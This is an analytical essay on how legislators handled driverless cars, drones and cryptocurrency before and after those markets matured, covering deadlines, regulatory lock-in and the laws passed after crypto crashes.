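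If there was any fatigue, it came after 2021, when the cars were late and members of Congress introduced fewer bills. But the drop may also be due to timing. Congress passed a large infrastructure law in 2021 and the next one was not due until 2026, so sponsors had no obvious bill to attach theirs to.

### Federal rules without a statute

NHTSA had to rely on its existing powers, which Congressional Research Service (2026) lists as setting vehicle standards, investigating, ordering recalls and making rules. These powers date back to a 1966 law, passed before any serious forecast of driverless cars, and they had more effect than any bill text left over from the boom.

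The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued voluntary guidance in 2017 and last supplemented it in 2020. Its first binding rule written for driverless vehicles, on protecting their occupants, came in 2022, according to Dentons' *Guide to Autonomous Vehicles in the US* (2026). Under President Biden, NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes, and in the last days of his administration it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme of federal oversight. NHTSA withdrew that proposal in June 2026 after companies indicated that few would join and safety groups objected that a voluntary programme was too weak, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

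Rules that make it easier to deploy self-driving cars have since moved faster than rules that constrain them. Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed to free vehicles without manual controls from requirements for gear displays, windshield wipers, defrosters and foot brakes. Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the agency proposed further equipment rules in October, including cyan lights.

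The rule on how the cars must drive is at a much earlier stage. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies", the things an automated car must be able to do on the road, and devise tests for them. He wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The first step is a request for public comment, according to the Office of Management and Budget's entry for the rulemaking.

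Problems with cars already in service prompted this work. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links it to problems at Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Forecasts in 2017 had not led NHTSA to write such a rule.

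On September 3, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy published a national strategy for automated vehicles. It promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", fewer regulatory barriers, and easier travel between states (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The strategy is guidance for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and creates no binding duties (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). The administration still needs Congress for much of what the 2017 bills offered. In a July letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Duffy asked members to lift "restrictive deployment caps" and to create a pilot programme that could preempt state laws.

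### The bills of 2026

Latta's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has the same name as the old bill but somewhat different terms. A company would write and self-certify a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is safe. States and cities could not regulate vehicles with a safety case on file, though they might keep some rules for vehicles already in use. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told a House hearing in January that the draft did not require companies to submit the cases routinely. Brooks (2026) also expressed "grave concerns" in written testimony about the breadth of federal authority in the bill.

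A House subcommittee approved the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The House had passed the 2017 bill without a recorded vote, so agreement had become harder as self-driving cars came into use.

Experience with the cars is one likely reason for the change. Representative Lori Trahan wanted more data on unexpected stops after a blackout in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking traffic. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that by July the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's growth when he took office, was backing a federal bill on robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews. Congress was also more partisan by then, and its margins were thin, so the change does not prove that early votes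 are easier. But it is consistent with the history of the state laws, where opponents organised once they could see robotaxis working.

Legislation on automated trucks got further than legislation on self-driving cars. The 2017 bills left out heavy trucks, but in May 2026 the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway bill with federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles. It would let the federal trucking regulator override some state rules and require a human aboard automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Only one committee member from each party voted against it.

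Congress did not finish the highway bill before the midterms and instead extended the old law to December 11, 2026. Wilson (2026), in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, attributes this partly to reluctance to explain the cost to voters. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged a law on self-driving passenger cars unlikely in that session because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption. Any bill still pending when the session ends in early January 2027 will die.

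The truck provisions may survive. After Democrats won the House in November, advocacy groups asked them to abandon the highway bill, partly because the groups said it would speed the rollout of untested vehicles. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, refused to start from scratch because "we just don't have the time". Lawmakers would be expected to keep a ready-made framework for this reason, but this text is only months old and owes little to the boom of 2017.

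### Whether the failure cost lives

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that Congress made a deadly mistake. Their essay, the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, starts from more than 278,000 American road deaths between 2018 and 2024. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of them, but they think earlier and wider use of the cars would have saved many lives, because there was already "clear evidence" that the cars were safer than the average driver. They blame the defeat on unions, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups whose warnings, in their view, had little basis in fact. (They date the collapse to 2017. The Senate bill died in December 2018.)

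They conclude that delay in AI also has victims, though nobody can name them. With more than 1,500 AI proposals pending in the states, they want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of leading models. Frazier and Dickinson had earlier argued that early statutes lock in mistakes. The two positions are consistent only if the danger comes mainly from restrictive laws, and Florida's three versions of its enabling law suggest that it does not.

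Safety groups gave most of their reply in 2018. Jack Gillis of the Consumer Federation of America said the Senate bill would have put "unproven driverless cars" on the road on a massive scale without enough oversight (Eno Center for Transportation, *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress*, 2018). The groups wanted federal minimum standards, including a "vision test" for the cars (Consumer Reports, *Joint Statement on Failure of Controversial Driverless Car Bill*). David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA then working for Consumer Reports, feared that rushing would delay the technology because the public would recoil each time a company failed. Brooks testified in 2026 that other ways to reduce the more than 100 road deaths a day already exist, but that without regulation, life-saving equipment usually reaches only buyers who pay extra.

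Frazier and Thierer offer no data from 2017 for their "clear evidence", and little could have existed. There was then about one traffic death per 86 million miles driven in the United States. Waymo announced late that year that its cars had driven four million miles on public roads, nearly all with a human ready to take over. A fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have caused about 0.05 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of safety. California's takeover reports had shown that other companies were further behind.

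The bills limited how many lives even safe self-driving cars could have saved. Suppose one maker had used its full allowance under the House bill, 275,000 cars over four years, and each car had then driven 50,000 miles a year as a taxi. At the 2017 rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 160 deaths a year. If the cars had prevented 90% of those deaths, they would have saved about 145 lives a year, out of roughly 40,000 annual road deaths. Several makers together could have saved more, but none had a working robotaxi to mass-produce.

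The legal obstacles were also too small to support the argument. Waymo opened its Phoenix service in 2020 with ordinary minivans, which needed no exemption. General Motors did apply for one in 2018, for a car without a steering wheel, but its Cruise division missed its 2019 launch date because of ordinary engineering problems. Frazier and Thierer defend the bills by saying they left states "plenty of space" to regulate road safety. If so, the bills would probably not have opened New York or Boston to driverless cars, because the obstacle there was a requirement for a licensed operator in the car.

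Their better argument is that self-driving cars improve with miles driven, so a slow start may have led to more deaths later, even if the cars of 2017 were not ready. Cruise is the best evidence for Friedman's opposing fear. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors ended the taxi business a year later. A federal standard might have caught the fault, or might have slowed every company equally. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

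The case for a federal enabling law is much stronger now. Waymo's comparisons, which covered more than 100 million driverless miles by 2025, show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have in the same places. The exemption limit now constrains companies with working cars, such as Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls. Zoox had permission to demonstrate them, but in June 2026 it was still waiting for NHTSA to decide whether it could charge for rides. Congress could lift that limit without affecting state law. For AI, the record of 2018 also suggests a different lesson from the one Frazier and Thierer draw. The senators who blocked the bill objected to removing state rules before federal ones existed, and a federal AI bill built the same way would invite the same objection.

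## Drone rules: a deadline set too early

Congress never finished a law on self-driving cars, but it passed one on drones in 2012, when companies could hardly fly them legally. The FAA Modernization and Reform Act (Congress, 2012) required the transportation secretary to plan for the "safe integration" of civilian drones into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. Integration meant that drones would fly routinely among other aircraft under general rules instead of by case-by-case permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies pilots and aircraft and runs air traffic control, was responsible for the work. The agency missed the deadline, and its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes full integration as something it is working toward.

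### What people expected

The best-known forecast came after the law. On December 1, 2013, Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, showed a delivery drone on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and guessed that customers might receive parcels by air in four or five years. He said this could not happen before 2015 because the FAA's rules would not be ready sooner, so his forecast relied partly on Congress's deadline. *FAA won’t meet 2015 deadline for drone safety* (Jansen, 2014) mentions projections that drones would generate $82 billion in economic activity over a decade.

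Wing, a sister company of Google, began delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia, in October 2019, ten months after Bezos's five years ran out. Amazon began its own deliveries in December 2022, only in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. In 2025 it was serving parts of a few metropolitan areas. Bezos was nearly right if he meant that some company would be delivering by drone, but still wrong 13 years later if he meant an ordinary service for Amazon's customers. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the FAA's next drone rule a starting point for operating at commercial scale.

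Officials underestimated how quickly other drones would spread. In 2014 the FAA expected roughly 7,500 active drones in the United States within five years, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Cheap, ready-to-fly camera drones had gone on sale the year before. By January 2021 Americans had made more than 1.7 million drone registrations, and 203,000 people held a drone pilot's certificate, as Thompson Coburn's *FAA ends 2020 with announcement of two major drone rules* (2021) reported. By September 2026 there were nearly half a million certified pilots, according to DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026). The drones that spread in large numbers were camera drones, many of them flown by hobbyists.

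### Why the FAA missed the date

The Act's intermediate deadlines ran past its deadline for integration. The secretary had a year, until February 2013, to send Congress the plan. The FAA then had 18 months to publish a final rule for drones under 55 pounds and a proposed rule to carry out the rest of the plan, and another 16 months to finish the second rule. If the secretary and the FAA had used all the time allowed, they would have finished in December 2015, more than two months after the integration deadline.

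The engineering was also unfinished. Pilots are supposed to see and avoid other aircraft, but a drone has no pilot on board to do so. In June 2014 the department's inspector general found that, after years of work with industry, the FAA still had no agreed standards for technology to detect and avoid other aircraft or to keep a reliable data link with the ground, AIN (2014) reported. According to Adweek, FAA officials told the auditors that the main reason for the latest delay to the small-drone rule was concern about privacy. In public, the agency pointed to automatic spending cuts and a three-week government shutdown (Lowy of the Associated Press carried its statement). The auditors' technical explanation deserves more weight because an agency has an interest in blaming causes outside itself. Later events also support it, since the FAA was still struggling with collision avoidance in 2026.

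Section 333 of the Act gave the secretary 180 days to decide whether some drones could fly safely before the general rules were ready. The FAA granted the first exemptions for commercial filming in September 2014, about two years after that deadline, to six film and television companies. Other operators had to file their own petitions, and an exemption normally required a pilot certified to fly crewed aircraft, even for a wedding photographer's two-pound drone. The FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by the time a general rule replaced most of them in 2016. Hampton (2014), of the inspector general's office, told a House hearing that police forces and other public bodies also needed approval case by case.

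Section 333 was written for temporary permissions, but it also supported the permanent rule. When a hobbyist challenged the 2016 rule in court, the FAA relied mainly on section 333 for its authority to issue it. In *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2018) agreed that the section was sufficient. This makes section 333 a fair example of a ready-made framework, though it was only four years old when the FAA issued the rule.

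### The rules and their deadlines

The FAA published its small-drone rule, Part 107, in June 2016. It let anyone with a drone pilot's certificate, which requires a written test but no flying lessons, operate a drone under 55 pounds for business. The pilot had to keep the drone in sight and fly by day, or in twilight with collision lights. Those terms suited photographers and roof inspectors, but a company that wanted to send parcels across a town still needed special permission.

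The next significant rules came in January 2021 (Jones Day, *FAA Issues First Major Unmanned Aircraft Rules Since 2016*, 2021). One allowed some flights over people, and the other required Remote ID, a radio signal that works roughly like a car's number plate. Under the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a new drone must broadcast an identifying number, its speed, and the positions of the drone and its controls from takeoff to shutdown.

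Part 108 covers drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which most delivery depends on. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and another 16 months to finish it. The agency published the proposal in August 2025, eleven months late. Because the 16 months ran from the proposal, the delay also moved the final deadline from January 2026 to December 7, 2026.

| Step | Due | Done | Delay |
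|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on early flights (section 333) | August 2012 | First filming exemptions, September 2014 | 25 months |
| Small-drone rule (Part 107) | August 2014 | June 2016 | 22 months |
| Full integration | September 2015 | Not done | Over 11 years so far |
| Remote ID rule | About July 2018 | January 2021 | About 30 months |
| Proposed rule for flights beyond sight (Part 108) | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |
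| Final Part 108 rule | December 7, 2026 | Under White House review on December 3, 2026 | Not yet late |

The White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The contested provision of the proposal would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions around airports and in the busiest airspace. The FAA reopened public comments on that provision in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The inspector general described much the same problem in 2014, which is a good reason to think that the technology, more than weariness among legislators, set the pace for delivery drones.

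### Section 336 as a case of lock-in

The 2012 Act also slowed regulation on purpose, because Section 336 barred the FAA from making any new rule "regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions. The operator had to fly it strictly for fun, follow the programme and safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation, give way to crewed aircraft, and warn any airport before flying within five miles of it. The aircraft could weigh no more than 55 pounds unless such an organisation had certified it. The FAA could still act against people who endangered other aircraft.

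The clause was the work of hobbyists who had no part in the drone boom but feared being caught up in it. The Academy of Model Aeronautics represents people who had been flying radio-controlled planes for decades, under voluntary FAA guidelines dating from 1981. Its members sent Congress more than 90,000 letters in a year, its president wrote in Model Aviation (2012). Their request was reasonable, since club members flew at known fields under their own safety code and the planned rules were for businesses.

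Then camera drones arrived. Most of their owners had no club or safety code, and they flew wherever there was something to film. The law firm Wiley's *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill* (2018) noted that many people flew casually without being hobbyists in the Academy's sense, and might find the commercial rules too onerous. Section 336 did not protect most of them, because they were not flying within a national organisation's programme. But a police officer who sees a drone above a crowd cannot tell whether its owner belongs to a club, so a duty that applied to only some hobbyists would have been very hard to enforce.

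In December 2015 the FAA required owners of small drones, including model aircraft, to register, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a number. John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington who argued his own case, sued. The FAA replied that the law had always required aircraft to be registered, and that it had only stopped exempting models. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2017) rejected this argument because the rule placed new duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. He accepted that registration might well improve safety, but said that changing the statute was up to Congress.

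The direct loss was small because Congress restored registration in the annual defence bill in December 2017, less than seven months after the ruling. In the meantime, the FAA kept applying registration to hobbyists outside section 336, and in August 2017 the court refused to hold the agency in contempt for it. Taylor's second suit, against Part 107, failed in July 2018 because the FAA had kept that rule within the law by exempting section 336 aircraft from everything except a ban on endangering others, which left the gap open.

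Section 336 did more harm to identification. In July 2016 Congress told the FAA to work on standards for identifying drones remotely, which should have led to rules or guidance by about July 2018. Yet the same statute, *Public Law 114–190* (2016), still used section 336 to define model aircraft, and section 336 barred the FAA from making new rules specifically for this large class of drones. An identification scheme that exempts them is much less useful, because a drone that sends no identification might be a threat or a club member's aeroplane.

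Congress repealed section 336 in October 2018. *Public Law 115–254* (2018) kept lighter rules for recreational flyers but now required them to register, pass a knowledge test, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and get permission to fly near airports. It also expressly allowed FAA rules on registration and remote identification for recreational drones. The FAA proposed its Remote ID rule in December 2019 and finalized it in January 2021. Most owners had until September 2023 to comply, and the agency then held off enforcement until March 2024. As a concession, clubs can apply for fixed sites where members may fly without broadcasting.

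The FAA took 27 months from the repeal of section 336 to the final rule. If it had worked at the same speed from July 2016, without the clause in the way, it would have finished around October 2018. The clause therefore delayed identification by at most about 27 months, and probably by less, since the agency could do preparatory work in the meantime and did convene an advisory committee. That is a real but modest delay for a law that is supposed to illustrate the danger of legislating early.

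Two things kept it modest. The FAA's basic law needs periodic renewal, so Congress had to reopen the subject in 2016 and again in 2018. The clause's opponents were also as well organised as its supporters. Police and security agencies wanted to know who was flying, and commercial operators had a reason to agree because the FAA described identification as the next step toward flights over people and beyond the operator's sight. Residents who might object to a state's ban on city robotaxi rules have neither advantage. Section 336 was also hard to remove because it was a statute. An agency can amend a bad rule by itself, as Nevada's motor vehicle department could, but it cannot amend a statute that forbids it to make rules.

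### State laws against police drones

Meanwhile, state legislators were reacting to civil liberties groups' warnings of routine surveillance from the air. The 2012 Act had required the transportation department to speed up drone approvals for police and other public agencies, including for flights by drones of 4.4 pounds or less. In February 2013, Seattle's mayor cancelled the city's police drone programme after public protests.

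The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 43 states that considered drone bills in 2013 and 13 that enacted them. Some of those laws only sought to attract drone businesses, but nine states restricted police use of drones. Virginia and North Carolina imposed moratoriums. Florida, Idaho, Illinois, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas generally required a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies such as immediate danger to life. Florida also made evidence gathered in violation of its law inadmissible and let people sue. The number of states requiring a warrant for drone surveillance or searches later grew to 18.

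These restrictive laws were based on a forecast. When they passed, few police departments had drones, and those that did needed federal permission to fly them. By 2020, researchers at Bard College had counted more than 1,500 state and local public safety agencies that owned drones. The warrant laws were already in place by then, and they still apply. Illinois agencies, for instance, have to report their drones to the state every year.

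Legislators have since loosened some of these laws. In 2021, Florida allowed police to watch crowds of 50 or more people from the air and to collect evidence at crime scenes. Illinois allowed police drones over parades and similar events in 2023, a year after a gunman killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park. Virginia replaced its moratorium with a warrant requirement in 2015. In each case the early law set the starting point, so police had to ask publicly for exceptions. Without it, civil liberties groups would have had to ask for limits on a practice already under way. The laws' weakness is that they cover only what legislators feared. Texas also restricted private photography by drone. Journalists challenged that part of the law in court, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2023.

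It is hard to say whether the warnings were false. The mass surveillance that worried people in 2013 did not appear within a few years, but the laws may be part of the reason. The laws do show that legislators will act on a warning before the danger is visible, at least when they are restricting their own state's police and no large industry is lobbying against the restrictions. State self-driving laws, which companies wanted, passed just as early.

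### Whether Congress grew tired

Congress stayed interested in drone rules. Committee leaders from both parties and both chambers asked for the 2014 audit. That December, members of a House subcommittee expressed frustration at the slow progress, while government and industry witnesses defended a methodical approach, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2014). Congress passed new drone provisions in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2024. More recently, the SAFER SKIES Act gave state and local police a way to act against dangerous drones. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) complain that only 46 agencies had received the necessary training by July 2026.

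Most of this activity is weak evidence against regulatory fatigue, because millions of real drones gave Congress new reasons to act. Delivery is a cleaner test. In October 2018, when Bezos's five years were almost up and had produced no delivery service, Congress told the FAA to write rules within a year for carrying goods by small drone. The agency instead let companies apply under existing airline procedures. Despite both disappointments, Congress ordered rules again in 2024, and that order produced Part 108.

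Congress also had earlier text to reuse. Parts of the 2018 Act are nearly identical to sections 331 to 336 of the 2012 Act, and others come from a 2017 bill that failed, as the drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht pointed out. Supporters of ready-made frameworks would expect this reuse of old drafts, but it also lets the less useful parts of an early law survive.

The deadline probably helped to keep Congress interested, because it made delay the FAA's failure rather than a company's. Legislators can do little except doubt a company that misses its own forecast, but when an agency misses a statutory date they can demand an explanation, order an audit and set another date, all of which is easy for them and popular with industry. Whether this made the FAA any faster is much less clear. When the 2015 deadline passed, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported the agency's position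 that integration would have to proceed "on an incremental basis". It was still proceeding that way in August 2026, when the FAA announced another round of trials to study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

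## Cryptocurrency: laws after booms and crashes

Unlike driverless taxis, bitcoin was available early, and people could trade it soon after it launched in 2009. The premature claims were about cryptocurrency's uses. Promoters said it would soon replace banks and payment cards, and buyers bid up prices on that expectation and then sold. Bitcoin peaked in late 2013, late 2017 and late 2021, losing at least three quarters of its value after each peak, and each boom led to some new law.

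### The theory that law follows crashes

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Banner looked at three centuries of English and American markets and found that bursts of new regulation followed crashes, while faster information, from express stagecoaches to the telephone, brought none. Parliament considered new rules in the early 1720s and five more times by 1773, always after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed its first significant securities law after the crash of 1792, and Congress passed the federal securities acts after the crash of 1929. Banner argues that the public always distrusts speculators, but while prices rise, too many people are making money to want restrictions. He calls this a general trend and admits exceptions in both directions.

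Luzi Hail, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, and his co-authors tested the idea on more than 2,000 episodes of corporate scandal in 26 countries over 200 years. Scandals helped to forecast regulation, but regulation also helped to forecast later scandals, so the laws did not simply fix the problem.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes how financial laws weaken after they pass. Investors are numerous and badly organised, while the finance industry is rich and cohesive. A crisis lets an ambitious politician organise investors. When public attention fades, the industry wins weaker rules, milder enforcement and eventually amendments, a pattern Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Gerding, in *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation*, describes how legislators repeal rules in the boom that follows, agencies grant exemptions and enforce less, and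 firms break more rules because the profit comes at once and the penalty much later.

If crypto fits these accounts, restrictive laws should follow its crashes, and its booms should bring looser ones. Four of the main laws can be set against the price of bitcoin:

| Law | Work began | Adopted | Bitcoin's price at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's BitLicense | August 2013, in a boom | June 2015 | About 80% below its peak |
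| Wyoming's first token laws | Early 2018, just after a peak | March 2018 | About 55% below its peak |
| EU Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation | March 2018; proposed September 2020 | April 2023 (Parliament's vote) | About 60% below its peak |
| GENIUS Act (federal) | February 2025, in a boom | July 2025 | Within 5% of its record |

Three of the four passed in a slump, but this is weak support for Banner. New York began work before the crash that preceded its rule, and the EU proposed its law two years before the 2022 crash. Because crypto booms have been short, a rule that takes two years to write will often come out in a slump, whatever prompted the rule. Wyoming's laws don't fit Banner's account either, because they loosened restrictions while prices were falling.

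### New York's BitLicense

Benjamin Lawsky, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, opened an inquiry into Bitcoin businesses in August 2013 and held hearings the following January. A month after the hearings, Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most bitcoin trading, went bankrupt and reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing. Lawsky proposed a licensing rule in July 2014 and finished it in June 2015. The failure of Mt. Gox probably made the rule easier to defend, but he was already working on it when the exchange failed.

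Under the rule, a company that stores, exchanges or transmits cryptocurrency for New Yorkers needs a licence, soon known as the BitLicense. The company must hold as much capital as the department requires, check its customers' identities and ask permission before it launches a materially new product. At least ten companies stopped serving the state in 2015 rather than apply, and the department had granted only a handful of licences by the end of 2017.

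The early rule protected some New Yorkers in the crash of 2022. FTX, then one of the world's largest exchanges, never obtained a licence for its American branch, so New Yorkers could not open accounts there. But the rule did not fully protect customers of Gemini, an exchange that the department did supervise. Gemini offered a lending product through a partner that froze withdrawals that November, and customers lost access to about $900 million for more than a year.

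Lawsky had written the BitLicense under his agency's existing powers, so his successors could add to it without a legislative vote. In June 2022 the agency told issuers of dollar-backed coins to hold full reserves, redeem the coins at face value and have accountants check the reserves every month. Congress put similar requirements into federal law three years later.

### Token sales, the SEC and Wyoming

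In 2017 companies raised money by selling new digital tokens online in sales called initial coin offerings. Buyers usually got tokens for use in a product that did not exist yet. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share and bond markets, did not need a new law to respond. In a July 2017 report, it applied a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts.

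Most of the lawsuits came after prices had collapsed. The messaging company Telegram, for example, had raised $1.7 billion for tokens it had not yet delivered when the SEC sued in October 2019. The next year it agreed to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million fine. The SEC relied on the Securities Act of 1933, so a law that Congress passed after an earlier crash provided a framework for a new market 84 years later. The law was an imperfect fit, and companies have complained ever since that rules written for shares and stock exchanges make little sense for tokens.

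Wyoming's legislators instead wanted to attract cryptocurrency businesses. In March 2018 they exempted some tokens from the state's securities law, and cryptocurrency from its property tax and its rules on money transfers. They continued during the slump. In early 2019, with bitcoin below $4,000, they created a special bank charter for companies that hold digital assets. Other states similarly kept passing laws to allow robotaxis after the vehicles failed to arrive on schedule. But Wyoming could not waive federal law. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve refused an account to Custodia, a bank with the new charter, which left it without direct access to the national payment system.

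### Libra and the EU regulation

In June 2019 Facebook, which then had about 2.4 billion monthly users, announced Libra, a planned stablecoin, meaning a digital coin whose issuer tries to hold its value steady. An association of companies in Switzerland would run it and back it with a basket of national currencies and government debt. TechCentral reported that within three months the European Commission, which drafts EU law, was considering a specific framework for Libra, and France's central bank governor had warned of money laundering. Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner predicted in *Regulating Libra* that the reactions of governments, banks and other technology companies might matter more than the coin itself.

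The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020. When Eckhardt (2021) analysed the proposal in *Regulating Crypto-Assets*, Facebook's stablecoin project had been renamed Diem and was due to launch that year. American regulators withheld their approval, the project never launched, and the association behind it sold its assets to a Californian bank in January 2022. EU negotiators settled the text of MiCA in June 2022, and its stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024.

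MiCA had other causes besides Libra. In 2018 the Commission asked the EU's banking and securities authorities whether existing law covered crypto-assets. In January 2019, before Libra was announced, they replied that most fell outside EU financial rules. Several member states had also begun writing their own laws, which threatened to split the single market, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2020). In TRM Labs' *Key Takeaways from a conversation with the European Commission’s Peter Kerstens*, Kerstens, the Commission official who designed MiCA, traces the duty to publish a "white paper" describing each token and its risks to the coin offerings, the marketing rules to sellers who had promised buyers a Lamborghini within weeks, and the stablecoin rules to Libra.

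The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe went further in Oxford Law Blogs' *Building a European market for crypto-assets* (2020), calling the whole regime essentially a response to Libra. Kerstens has a stake in presenting the law as balanced, but the dates support his version over Ringe's. Without Libra, the EU would probably still have passed a disclosure law for tokens, but it would have regulated stablecoins much more lightly. The Commission judged the crypto market too small to threaten financial stability but warned that stablecoins could change this, so the strictest part of MiCA was based on a warning about a product that did not yet exist.

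Libra failed, but the danger officials had in mind grew anyway. Stablecoins in circulation rose from about $5 billion when Facebook announced Libra to about $250 billion in mid-2025. By then MiCA required issuers in the EU to hold reserves and redeem coins on demand. Circle, which issues the second-largest dollar coin, got a European licence in July 2024. Tether, which issues the largest, did not seek one, and exchanges withdrew its coin from European customers.

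MiCA also reflects Libra, the product that prompted it. It has one category for tokens that track a basket of assets or currencies, as Libra was meant to, and another for tokens that track a single currency. By mid-2025 no company had been authorised to issue the basket kind, because nearly everyone was using coins tied to the dollar. Ringe had warned in 2020 that broad definitions based on the market at the time could stop that market from changing, and that European supervisors lacked the staff and technology to keep up.

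Some of that has happened. Eight months after MiCA fully applied, EU institutions were arguing over whether a European company and a foreign one may jointly issue identical, interchangeable coins. ECRI (2025), a Brussels institute that studies consumer finance, called this MiCA's first major interpretive crisis and argued that banning the arrangement would harm consumers. PYMNTS's *Brussels Wants Crypto Control. Washington Wants Momentum* reported that in May 2026 the Commission asked the public whether MiCA was still "fit for purpose". Kerstens sees no need for a second version, and in Ledger Insights' *MiCAR Architect* he attributes the demand for one mainly to the European Central Bank. The lock-in looks mild so far, since Brussels reopened the subject within two years and the empty category does little harm.

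PYMNTS also describes MiCA as a response to the failures of 2021 to 2023, including FTX, but the European Commission published its proposal before any of those failures. A law that passes soon after a crash can easily look like a result of it, which is a reason to be a little wary of historical lists that match crashes with laws.

### Congress after FTX

The crypto market was briefly worth $3 trillion in late 2021, yet no federal agency had clear authority over the exchanges where people bought coins. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said most coins were probably securities and therefore under the SEC's authority. The industry preferred the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which already oversaw derivatives tied to bitcoin but not trading in bitcoin itself. By November 2022, members of Congress had introduced at least five bills that would have named a main regulator, but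 none had left committee, according to Roll Call's *As FTX burned, lawmakers said to be dithering over regulator* (2022).

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the best-known advocate of a bill by Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman that favoured the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. He testified before at least three committees and gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections. His gifts included at least $26,600 to Stabenow and $8,700 to Boozman, according to CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after reports that it had lent billions of dollars to Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

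Some observers expected the crash to lead to a law. Christopher LaVigne, a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, compared it to the fires that led hotels to install extinguishers, and others recalled the statutes that followed Enron and the 2008 crisis. Congress already had an obvious bill to pass, but Bankman-Fried had promoted it, which made it embarrassing and unusable. Kristin Smith of the Blockchain Association, an industry group, said that its terms had very much favoured FTX's business model. The Block's *Bankman-Fried-backed bill on hold until next Congress, says Senate chair* reported that Stabenow had put the bill off in December until the next Congress.

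Interest in the Senate then fell quickly. *Congress may be done with crypto* (Zeballos-Roig, 2023) reported that in June 2023 Stabenow and Boozman's bill was waiting behind the farm bill, and that Senator Mike Rounds doubted there was enough consensus to do anything that year. When Gensler appeared before the Senate Banking Committee that September, most members never mentioned digital assets, and several asked about AI instead. *The Senate is getting sick of crypto* (Schwartz, 2023) described Senator Tim Scott asking colleagues to raise crypto after his own time ran out.

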